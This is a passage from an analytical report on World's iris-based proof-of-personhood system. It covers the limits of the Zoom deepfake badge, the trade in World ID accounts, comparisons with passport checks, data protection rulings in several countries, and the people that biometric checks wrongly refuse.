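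After one successful check, the badge stays on that Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. The badge means only that someone using the account passed the three-way match within that period. The person now on screen could be someone else, and the current video could contain synthetic images.

If someone took over an account at a random moment while its badge was valid, the badge would last another 12 hours on average under the default setting and another 15 days under the longest setting, which is a month, unless something cancelled it. A month is a strange choice for a product meant to stop impersonation during a call. Customers presumably want it because daily selfies annoy staff.

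| Situation while the badge is valid | Would a fresh check help? |
|---|---|
| Somebody else is using the owner's Zoom account | Yes, unless they can also pass the selfie check |
| The owner appears as a lifelike avatar of themselves | Probably not, because the faces match |
| The owner is acting under threat | No |
| The owner is part of the fraud | No |

Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings* reports that the beta let hosts check people in the waiting room or at any point in a call. An employee who is told during a call to pay out millions should ask for a new check then, even if the screen already shows a blue badge.

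The badge doesn't establish a name either. World ID holds no legal name in its basic form, and the name under the video comes from the Zoom account. If a company controls who gets its Zoom accounts, the badge can support the claim that a participant is its finance director. But an outsider could have a genuine badge under any name that Zoom lets them display. Nusca (2026) writes in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that the badge signals that people are who they claim to be. Zoom claims only that the participant is human and matches their enrolment.

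World has used the Arup fraud to advertise the product. The badge could have helped there, but only if Arup had enrolled its senior staff and taught everyone to distrust a director without one. Otherwise, a missing badge means little because few people have one. If the 1.1 million members in North America are mostly in the United States and Canada, only about one person in 350 there could show a badge. World's plan to put Orbs in its clients' offices therefore makes sense. A company can enrol all its staff and then treat a missing badge as a warning, though it cannot do the same with its own clients and suppliers.

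### Dependence on one company

Matt Moynahan is the chief executive of GetReal Security, which sells competing defences against deepfakes. In a blog post quoted by Biometric Update, he calls World "crypto-native, consumer-focused, hardware-dependent, single-modality" and complains that it verifies people at one point in time. He argues that the threats to a company's boardroom differ from those facing a teenager in Nairobi who signs up for $40 in tokens.

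World replies that its 2026 upgrade made the system suitable for business use. A World ID no longer depends on a single device or app. Members can replace a compromised key and recover a lost account, and a service can confirm that the same verified person is present throughout a session.

Moynahan has a stake in the argument, but some of his objections still hold after the reply. Replaceable keys address the worry about a stolen phone. Confirming a session would address the complaint about timing if services used it, but a badge that lasts 30 days is exactly the kind of check he objects to. The term "single-modality" is only half right, because World uses the iris at enrolment and the face afterwards, though on a Zoom call the check relies on the face alone. The point about the tokens concerns where the system came from, which is little evidence of whether it works.

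His most serious point is the dependence on hardware, which the upgrade does not remove. People can enrol only through an Orb, which Tools for Humanity designs. Anyone who could sign data as a genuine Orb could enrol people who do not exist, and the search would not catch them because invented irises match nobody's. World could stop trusting that Orb once it noticed, but would have to work out which of the people enrolled there were real. Annett and colleagues call the system a single global point of failure.

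Sada told Fortune that "everything is open source and auditable", but the project left out the Orb's fraud checks when it published the rest of the code. Even complete source code would not show which version a particular Orb is running.

World also depends on Tools for Humanity staying in business. The company told staff about layoffs in June 2026, and Torpey notes that World's token, WLD, had fallen about 95% from its peak by October. If the company closed, members would still have their keys and the published software, but somebody else would have to build Orbs and decide which ones to trust.

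### Accounts for sale, for hire or under pressure

People who want more than one World ID have a reason to buy someone else's. In May 2023 the project acknowledged that some people had accepted money to enrol and have their verified World ID sent to someone else's app. In September 2024 Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told parliament that police were investigating seven people suspected of dealing in Worldcoin accounts and tokens. These cases show that a market existed, but not how large it was. Even one sale per 1,000 accounts would amount to 18,000 sales.

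Face Auth makes an outright sale much less attractive. The buyer gets the phone or the keys, but the signed picture still shows the seller, so the buyer fails the first selfie check. Key recovery also discourages sales, because the seller can use it to take the account back, and buyers who know this will pay less. Both effects depend on how often websites ask for the selfie, and a site that accepts the key alone gets no protection from Face Auth.

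Renting is harder to stop. The real owner can take the selfie whenever a site asks for one and leave the rest to whoever is paying. No biometric check can detect this, since the right person is in front of the camera. More frequent checks make renting less convenient, because the owner has to be available each time, but someone poor enough to have enrolled for the tokens may still find a few selfies a day an easy way to earn money.

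The same holds for coercion, since an employer, a relative or an official who can make someone look into an Orb can also make them take a selfie. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) cites a 2022 MIT Technology Review investigation into how the project recruited its early members, some of whom enrolled for payment or under pressure. Courts and regulators in several countries have since objected to the payments. The payments also weaken uniqueness, because they attracted people who wanted the money and had little use for the credential, and who therefore have the least reason to keep it.

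Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, weighed these risks in an essay soon after World launched. According to Roberts (2023), he judged World a worthy attempt at a very hard problem, with real risks that the alternatives share in other forms. That comparison still seems right for the account market, since people can rent out any credential that belongs to them.

### Banks and government documents

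World now sells to banks, but it has not named one that uses its product. Abrams lists OpenExchange, Bain Capital, VanEck Funds and Outtake as design partners, and Torpey adds Pantera Capital. Several have a stake in World's success. Bain Capital's crypto arm took part in a $135 million sale of World's token, WLD, in May 2025, and Pantera led a $52.5 million sale in July 2026. Their interest is therefore weaker evidence of demand than a purchase by a bank that holds no WLD. World says the financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices, so the product may at least get a serious trial there.

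A bank may have little reason to want World ID for opening accounts. The bank has to know a customer's legal name, which a basic World ID deliberately omits, so it needs an identity document anyway. It can then match the customer's selfie to the portrait on that document without an Orb.

Documents can also support proof of personhood. Many passports contain a chip with data signed by the issuing state. A phone can read the chip and again use a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that the phone's owner holds a valid passport, while a nullifier computed from the passport data prevents a second account. World's system can link to passports in addition to the iris.

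This design needs no new scanner and no database of irises, and it works wherever people already have suitable passports. It is worse at limiting each person to one identity, because some people legally hold two passports and others obtain one under a false name. It also excludes people whose state gives them no passport. Everyone has to trust the state, which can issue passports to people who do not exist, just as a compromised Orb could enrol them. The state may also hold the data needed to recompute the nullifiers and identify the citizen behind an account, unless the design adds a secret that the state does not know.

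An iris search is better than a passport check at catching one person who enrols under two names, and it works across borders. This is most useful to a website that wants one vote or one free account per person and doesn't need names. A passport suits a bank better. For a video call between colleagues, the employer already knows who works there and could check faces against its own enrolment pictures.

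## Consent, data protection law and the people refused

Employers that keep enrolment pictures of staff, banks that store selfies and projects that store iris codes all take on legal duties as well as a security risk. Most data protection laws allow a biometric check only if people freely consent or another legal ground applies, and only if the organisation needs the data, keeps it no longer than necessary and can delete it. Several regulators and one court have applied these tests to World, whose design makes deletion unusually hard.

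### The GDPR and the Illinois Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data that comes from technical processing of a person's features and allows or confirms their unique identification. A template computed from a passport photo therefore counts as biometric data, while the photo itself does not. Organisations may not process biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, and most of the others depend on a specific law or a special situation. The exceptions do not include a "legitimate interest", such as preventing fraud, which many companies use to justify processing ordinary personal data.

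Consent under the GDPR must be free, specific and informed. People can withdraw it at any time, and the organisation must then usually erase the data.

Since 2008, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act has required companies to tell people in writing what they collect and for how long, and to obtain a written release. A company must destroy the data once it has served its purpose, or three years after the company's last contact with the person, whichever comes first. People can sue without waiting for a regulator, and can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. The Act exempts government agencies and financial institutions covered by the main federal law on financial privacy, so a person who opens a bank account with a selfie has weaker rights over their face template in Illinois than in Germany.

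A recent Illinois ruling matters to any company that says it cannot read the data it stores. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* that on 30 September a judge let most of a case against Apple continue. The case concerns the face templates, each made of 128 numbers, that the iPhone's photo app computes. Apple may still win, but the judge held that encrypted templates in its cloud still count as Apple's under the Act, so encryption alone did not end the case.

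### Paying people to agree

World gave people tokens of its cryptocurrency for enrolling. The High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) is the most detailed ruling on whether people offered this reward could consent freely. Five civil-society groups brought the case and valued the tokens at about $50. The court found that consent was not free, specific or informed. It said people may have felt they had to agree to get the reward, especially if they were poor and knew little about their privacy rights. Local operators had often installed the app and accepted the terms for them. World's companies had also kept processing data after the data protection commissioner told them to restrict it.

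The court gave the companies seven days to erase the Kenyan data under the commissioner's supervision. It also prohibited them from collecting more without a proper risk assessment, or by offering people tokens for their consent. World could therefore return to Kenya if it met these conditions and registered. The Katiba Institute, one of the claimants, later welcomed the deletion and commended the commissioner for ensuring full compliance.

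The Kenyan court largely inferred the pressure from the circumstances, but the Philippine privacy commission had statements from users. BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH* summarises the commission's 66-page order, dated 23 September 2025. One user swore that they had registered only because they were promised money. People received a 29-page technical privacy notice immediately before the scan. The commission concluded that the payments were "undue influence", according to GMA News' *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns*. World's local operator replied that the project had followed the law and called the order a surprising reversal after a change in the commission's leadership.

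Consent can be valid even when people are paid for it. Drug trials pay volunteers to take risks, but an ethics committee reviews the payment and staff have to explain the dangers. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found no comparable safeguards at World's sites, which investigators visited covertly ten times in the winter of 2023–24. According to the commissioner's report, *The Operation of the Worldcoin Project in Hong Kong*, operators didn't explain the risks, answer questions or check anyone's age, and the consent form and privacy notice were not available in Chinese. Many participants could not have known what they were agreeing to, whether or not they were offered tokens.

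In January 2026, World told Spain's regulator that people there would receive benefits such as digital subscriptions instead of tokens. This may put less pressure on someone who needs cash, but World would still be rewarding people for agreeing.

### Whether the scan is necessary

Hong Kong's commissioner also found the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive", because operators standing beside the Orb could see that a participant was human and less intrusive methods were available. The Philippine commission made a similar argument about people who register in person.

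World is trying to establish that a person is human and has not enrolled before, but this reasoning addresses only the first point. An operator can see that someone is human, but not whether they have already enrolled in another city. Hong Kong's published findings do not include a less intrusive way to detect a second enrolment. A passport check would detect many second enrolments, but it has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

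The finding on retention is easier to defend. World planned to keep face and iris images for up to ten years to train its AI models, and the commissioner saw no justification for this. World can catch a repeat enrolment with a template, without keeping the images. It later moved to storing the images only on members' phones, which answers much of this objection.

Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) sets out a more useful test of necessity in its *Advertencia* (2026), a formal warning to World's developer, Tools for Humanity. It says an organisation must choose the least intrusive of several equally effective methods and must consider one without biometrics. It also distinguishes a well-designed local check of one person from a search through many people, which usually needs a much stronger justification. By that standard, unlocking a phone with a face is easy to justify, but a permanent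 search through millions of irises is very hard to.

### Is a divided iris code anonymous?

World argues that the data it stores is anonymous. If so, the GDPR does not apply to that data and nobody has a right to have it erased. The Bavarian data protection authority, which leads the European investigation, rejected the argument in its decision on World. BayLDA (2025) answers the main points as follows:

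| World's argument | The authority's answer |
|---|---|
| An iris code is not linked to a name or a World ID | The code differs for every person, so it singles someone out without a name |
| World checks that someone is a unique human and does not identify them | World uses the code to distinguish one person from another, then grants or refuses registration and payment |
| Nobody can reconstruct an iris from its code | The legal definition does not require this |
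| Only World has the Orb and the algorithm that makes the codes | A capable outsider could obtain or build both, and a roughly similar code would be enough |

World's third argument is also doubtful on the facts, given the work on rebuilding irises from iris codes described earlier.

The authority overstates its case when it says that World could link a code to a name using ordinary pictures from social media, if their quality was good enough. In the tests of online portraits described earlier, only the sharpest pictures worked well. But the decision does not depend on this argument, because the authority had already found that the code identifies a person by itself.

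World also cited a 2016 judgment in which the EU's highest court said that data is not personal if linking it to someone is practically impossible. BayLDA replied that the judgment concerned internet addresses that change from one connection to the next. An iris code needs no such link, because it represents the same person for life.

The system World introduced in May 2024 is a harder case because it divides each code into shares that look random on their own. The Bavarian authority held that these shares are personal data too. World gained a better argument in September 2025, when the EU court ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal for the organisation that coded it but not necessarily for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. Garrigues' *Newsletter Economía del Dato* (2026) notes that the ruling challenges the traditional, absolute view of personal data.

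That helps a university holding a single share more than it helps World. The shares exist so that the system as a whole can tell whether a person looking into an Orb has enrolled before, which makes it hard to call the combined records anonymous.

World has kept to its position, and in January 2026 its developer told the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) that the current matching system "anonymizes data once it leaves the Orb". The AEPD replied that the Orb seems to turn pictures of a person into a biometric template and use it to check whether they have registered, which could count as processing biometric data. It also doubted that members fully control the pictures on their phones, because they can access them only through the company's app.

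### Erasing an iris the system has to remember

A system that must recognise people who enrol twice has to keep something derived from every iris, even if it splits that data up. World initially asked newcomers for consent to compare their iris codes with those already stored. It then kept each new code and compared it with those of all later newcomers. People had no say in this second step, for which World relied on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud.

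BayLDA decided that the storage also requires explicit consent and that World must let people erase both codes and shares. World objected that a system based on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of the World ID.

The conflict is real but narrower than World suggests. If a member has her data erased and returns to an Orb the next day, the system accepts her as new. She still has only one World ID if World cancelled the first when it erased her data. But the new ID contains a new secret, so every website receives a new nullifier, the value it uses to recognise repeat sign-ups. She could then claim a second free account or vote again in the same poll.

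World can therefore erase people's records and still limit each person to one World ID at a time, but not to one for life. The looser limit would be enough for many websites. A website that needed a stricter one could refuse IDs less than a few months old, though it would also turn away honest newcomers. World could instead make people wait before enrolling again, but it would have to keep a record of them during the wait, and the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay.

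For about five weeks from 2 April 2024, members could cancel their World ID and have their iris code deleted. The option ended in May, when World began dividing each code into shares, which gave members better protection against theft. World said it had deleted all the undivided codes and had no duty to delete the shares, since it did not consider them personal data.

The three-year limit in Illinois would create the same difficulty even without erasure requests. A project covered by the Act would have to destroy a member's template after three years of inactivity, and that person could then enrol again. The Kenyan order has a similar effect. If the deletion was complete, people who enrolled in Kenya can enrol again elsewhere, and those who do will have two World IDs unless World also cancelled the old ones.

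A legislature could settle the conflict by passing a law that lets an organisation keep templates for a stated purpose, with safeguards. India passed such a law for its Aadhaar identity number in 2016. Without such a law, a private project in Europe has to rely mainly on consent, which people can withdraw.

### Where the cases stand

The Bavarian decision dates from December 2024, but most of its orders take effect later. World has to erase the old codes and shares within a week of the decision becoming final. It then has a month to offer erasure and two months to obtain valid consent. BayLDA (2024) said in a press release that the company had already announced a court challenge. Those deadlines do not begin until the court proceedings end.

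The penalties for ignoring the orders are also small. They total €440,000 (eight payments of €50,000 and eight of €5,000), less than 1% of what World raised in its July 2026 token sale. The authority reserved the right to impose fines as well, which under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. So far it has reprimanded World for storing iris codes unencrypted from July 2023 to May 2024.

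Spain acted sooner, halting the project in March 2024 under an emergency power, and a national court refused to lift the measure (Boldova Marzo, 2024). According to UODO's *Worldcoin zobowiązuje się do zaprzestania działalności w Hiszpanii*, World then made a binding commitment to stay out of Spain until the end of 2024 or the final Bavarian decision. MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026) reports that World planned to reopen in Barcelona in February 2026 but postponed after a warning from the Spanish agency. The agency warned that the planned processing could break the law.

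Torpey also lists Portugal and Indonesia among the countries that have acted against World. Portugal was concerned about the scanning of minors, poor information and the lack of a way to delete data. Indonesia's complaint was mainly about the registration of World's local companies, so it is weak evidence on whether iris scanning is lawful.

| Place | Decision | Effect | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
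| Spain | March 2024 and February 2026 | Temporary halt, then a warning | World postponed its return |
| Portugal | March 2024 | Halt for 90 days | Portugal commented on the Bavarian draft |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Order to stop all scanning | The order gives no end date |
| Germany (Bavaria) | December 2024 | Orders to erase data and obtain explicit consent | World announced a court challenge |
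| Kenya | May 2025 | Deletion, and a ban on consent induced by tokens | A claimant reports full compliance |
| Indonesia | May 2025 | Suspension | The ministry summoned the local companies |
| Philippines | September 2025 | Order to stop all processing | World said it would ask the commission to reconsider |

World responded to the Philippine order to stop collecting biometric data with a motion for reconsideration, according to the Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025). Such a motion goes back to the commission that issued the order. The commission had required an immediate halt partly because biometric data is permanent. Hogan Lovells' *Philippines orders halt to biometric data collection by global identity platform* explains that the commission saw no effective legal or technical remedy after a leak.

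### When an employer or a bank asks

A worker may find it harder to refuse an employer than to turn down $50 in tokens. If a company enrols its staff for the Zoom badge and treats a missing badge as a warning, an employee who refuses the scan looks like a possible impostor in every meeting. Employees therefore become less free to refuse as the badge becomes more useful.

European regulators generally doubt that an employee's consent is free, because the employer has power over the employee's job. An employer would have a stronger case that consent was free if staff could choose an equally acceptable method instead of the scan, such as a security key and a call to a known number, and if managers did not see who had chosen which. The Illinois Act, by contrast, allows an employer to make a signed release a condition of employment. The employer must give notice, but the worker may have to choose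 between the scan and the job.

Similar disputes also arise outside video calls. In *Kenya Union of Journalists v Kenya Broadcasting Corporation*, reported by Kenya Law, a union challenged a biometric attendance system, arguing that the broadcaster had introduced it without the staff's consent. Recording attendance is a weaker reason for a biometric check than preventing fraud, because a card or a supervisor can usually record who is present.

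A bank's customers are freer to refuse a biometric check than its employees are, as long as another bank offers a different check. They become less free if most banks buy similar products. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes one such product, a package of liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents that World offers to banks. A branch visit is a real alternative to a 20-second selfie for customers who live nearby, but those who would lose half a day's pay to get there consent less freely than the form suggests.

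In the United States, Temoshok and colleagues require a service to obtain explicit consent before it captures a biometric, keep a record of that consent and publish how long it keeps the data. The service must also delete the data on request unless a law prevents it. These rules ensure that people know what they are agreeing to, but do much less to help them refuse without serious consequences. Deletion may also prevent people from recovering an account later, because some accounts can be recovered only by comparing the owner with the biometric collected at the start.

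### Who gets refused

People who agree to a check may still fail it. In the US tests of active liveness detection described earlier, people aged 46 and over failed much more often than younger people. Older customers are also more likely to need help with a phone, so trying again after a failed check can be hard for them.

Temoshok and colleagues limit such gaps by requiring that a system perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than overall. If a system wrongly rejects 1% of all genuine users, it may wrongly reject at most 1.25% of those in any group, or 125 in 10,000 instead of 100. In the US tests, the error rate was 9% for younger people and 20% for older ones. If the two groups were the same size, the overall rate would be 14.5%, and the rate for older people would be 38% above it, which would exceed the limit.

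Even a strict limit on differences between groups can miss disabled people, because testers usually group volunteers by age, sex and skin colour. Suppose that one in 1,000 genuine applicants has a condition that makes the check impossible. The system would then refuse 99 of the 99,000 genuine applicants in the earlier example for that reason, but its overall error rate would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point.

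India's Supreme Court addressed this problem in April 2025, in *Pragya Prasun v Union of India*. Acid-attack survivors with injured eyes could not complete online identity checks for services such as bank accounts, because the software asked them to blink. A blind man brought a related case about checks he could not complete without help. The court ruled that access to digital services is part of the constitutional right to life. It ordered the authorities to provide for other ways of proving liveness, keep paper-based checks available and have humans review rejected applications.

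Iris scanners exclude different people. Someone born without irises has little or nothing for the software to encode, and involuntary eye movements can blur the image. Liveness detection may correctly identify a prosthetic eye as artificial and reject the person wearing it. That person also cannot pass a check that requires a match on both eyes. A service could compare only one eye, but this would raise the risk of false matches.

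A false match in a deduplication search does a different kind of harm, because an honest newcomer is refused as already enrolled. At the cautious error rates in World's white paper, and with 17.9 million members, this would happen to about one newcomer in 56,000 under the both-eyes rule, and would have happened to roughly 160 people in all as the membership grew to that size. These numbers are small, but a person refused this way cannot change the eyes that caused the false match.

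World's consent form in Hong Kong warned that the system might make this mistake, but the PCPD found that users had no way to report a suspected error, which breached their right to have their data corrected.

World would have difficulty following NIST's rule that a human must review a suspected duplicate before the service refuses anyone. A bank's reviewer can compare two photographs, but World's matching operators hold only shares of iris codes, and the earlier member's pictures are on that member's phone. The reviewer could scan the newcomer again, which may reveal an error caused by a poor image. If the match persists, the newcomer has little evidence for an appeal because the design protects the earlier member's privacy.

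For ordinary identity checks, a trained referee can look at other evidence when the software fails. Temoshok and colleagues also provide for applicant references, who know the applicant and can vouch for them. A reference can help someone whose face no longer resembles their passport photograph. References help much less when someone is wrongly flagged as a duplicate, because a friend can confirm who that person is but not that they have never looked into an Orb.
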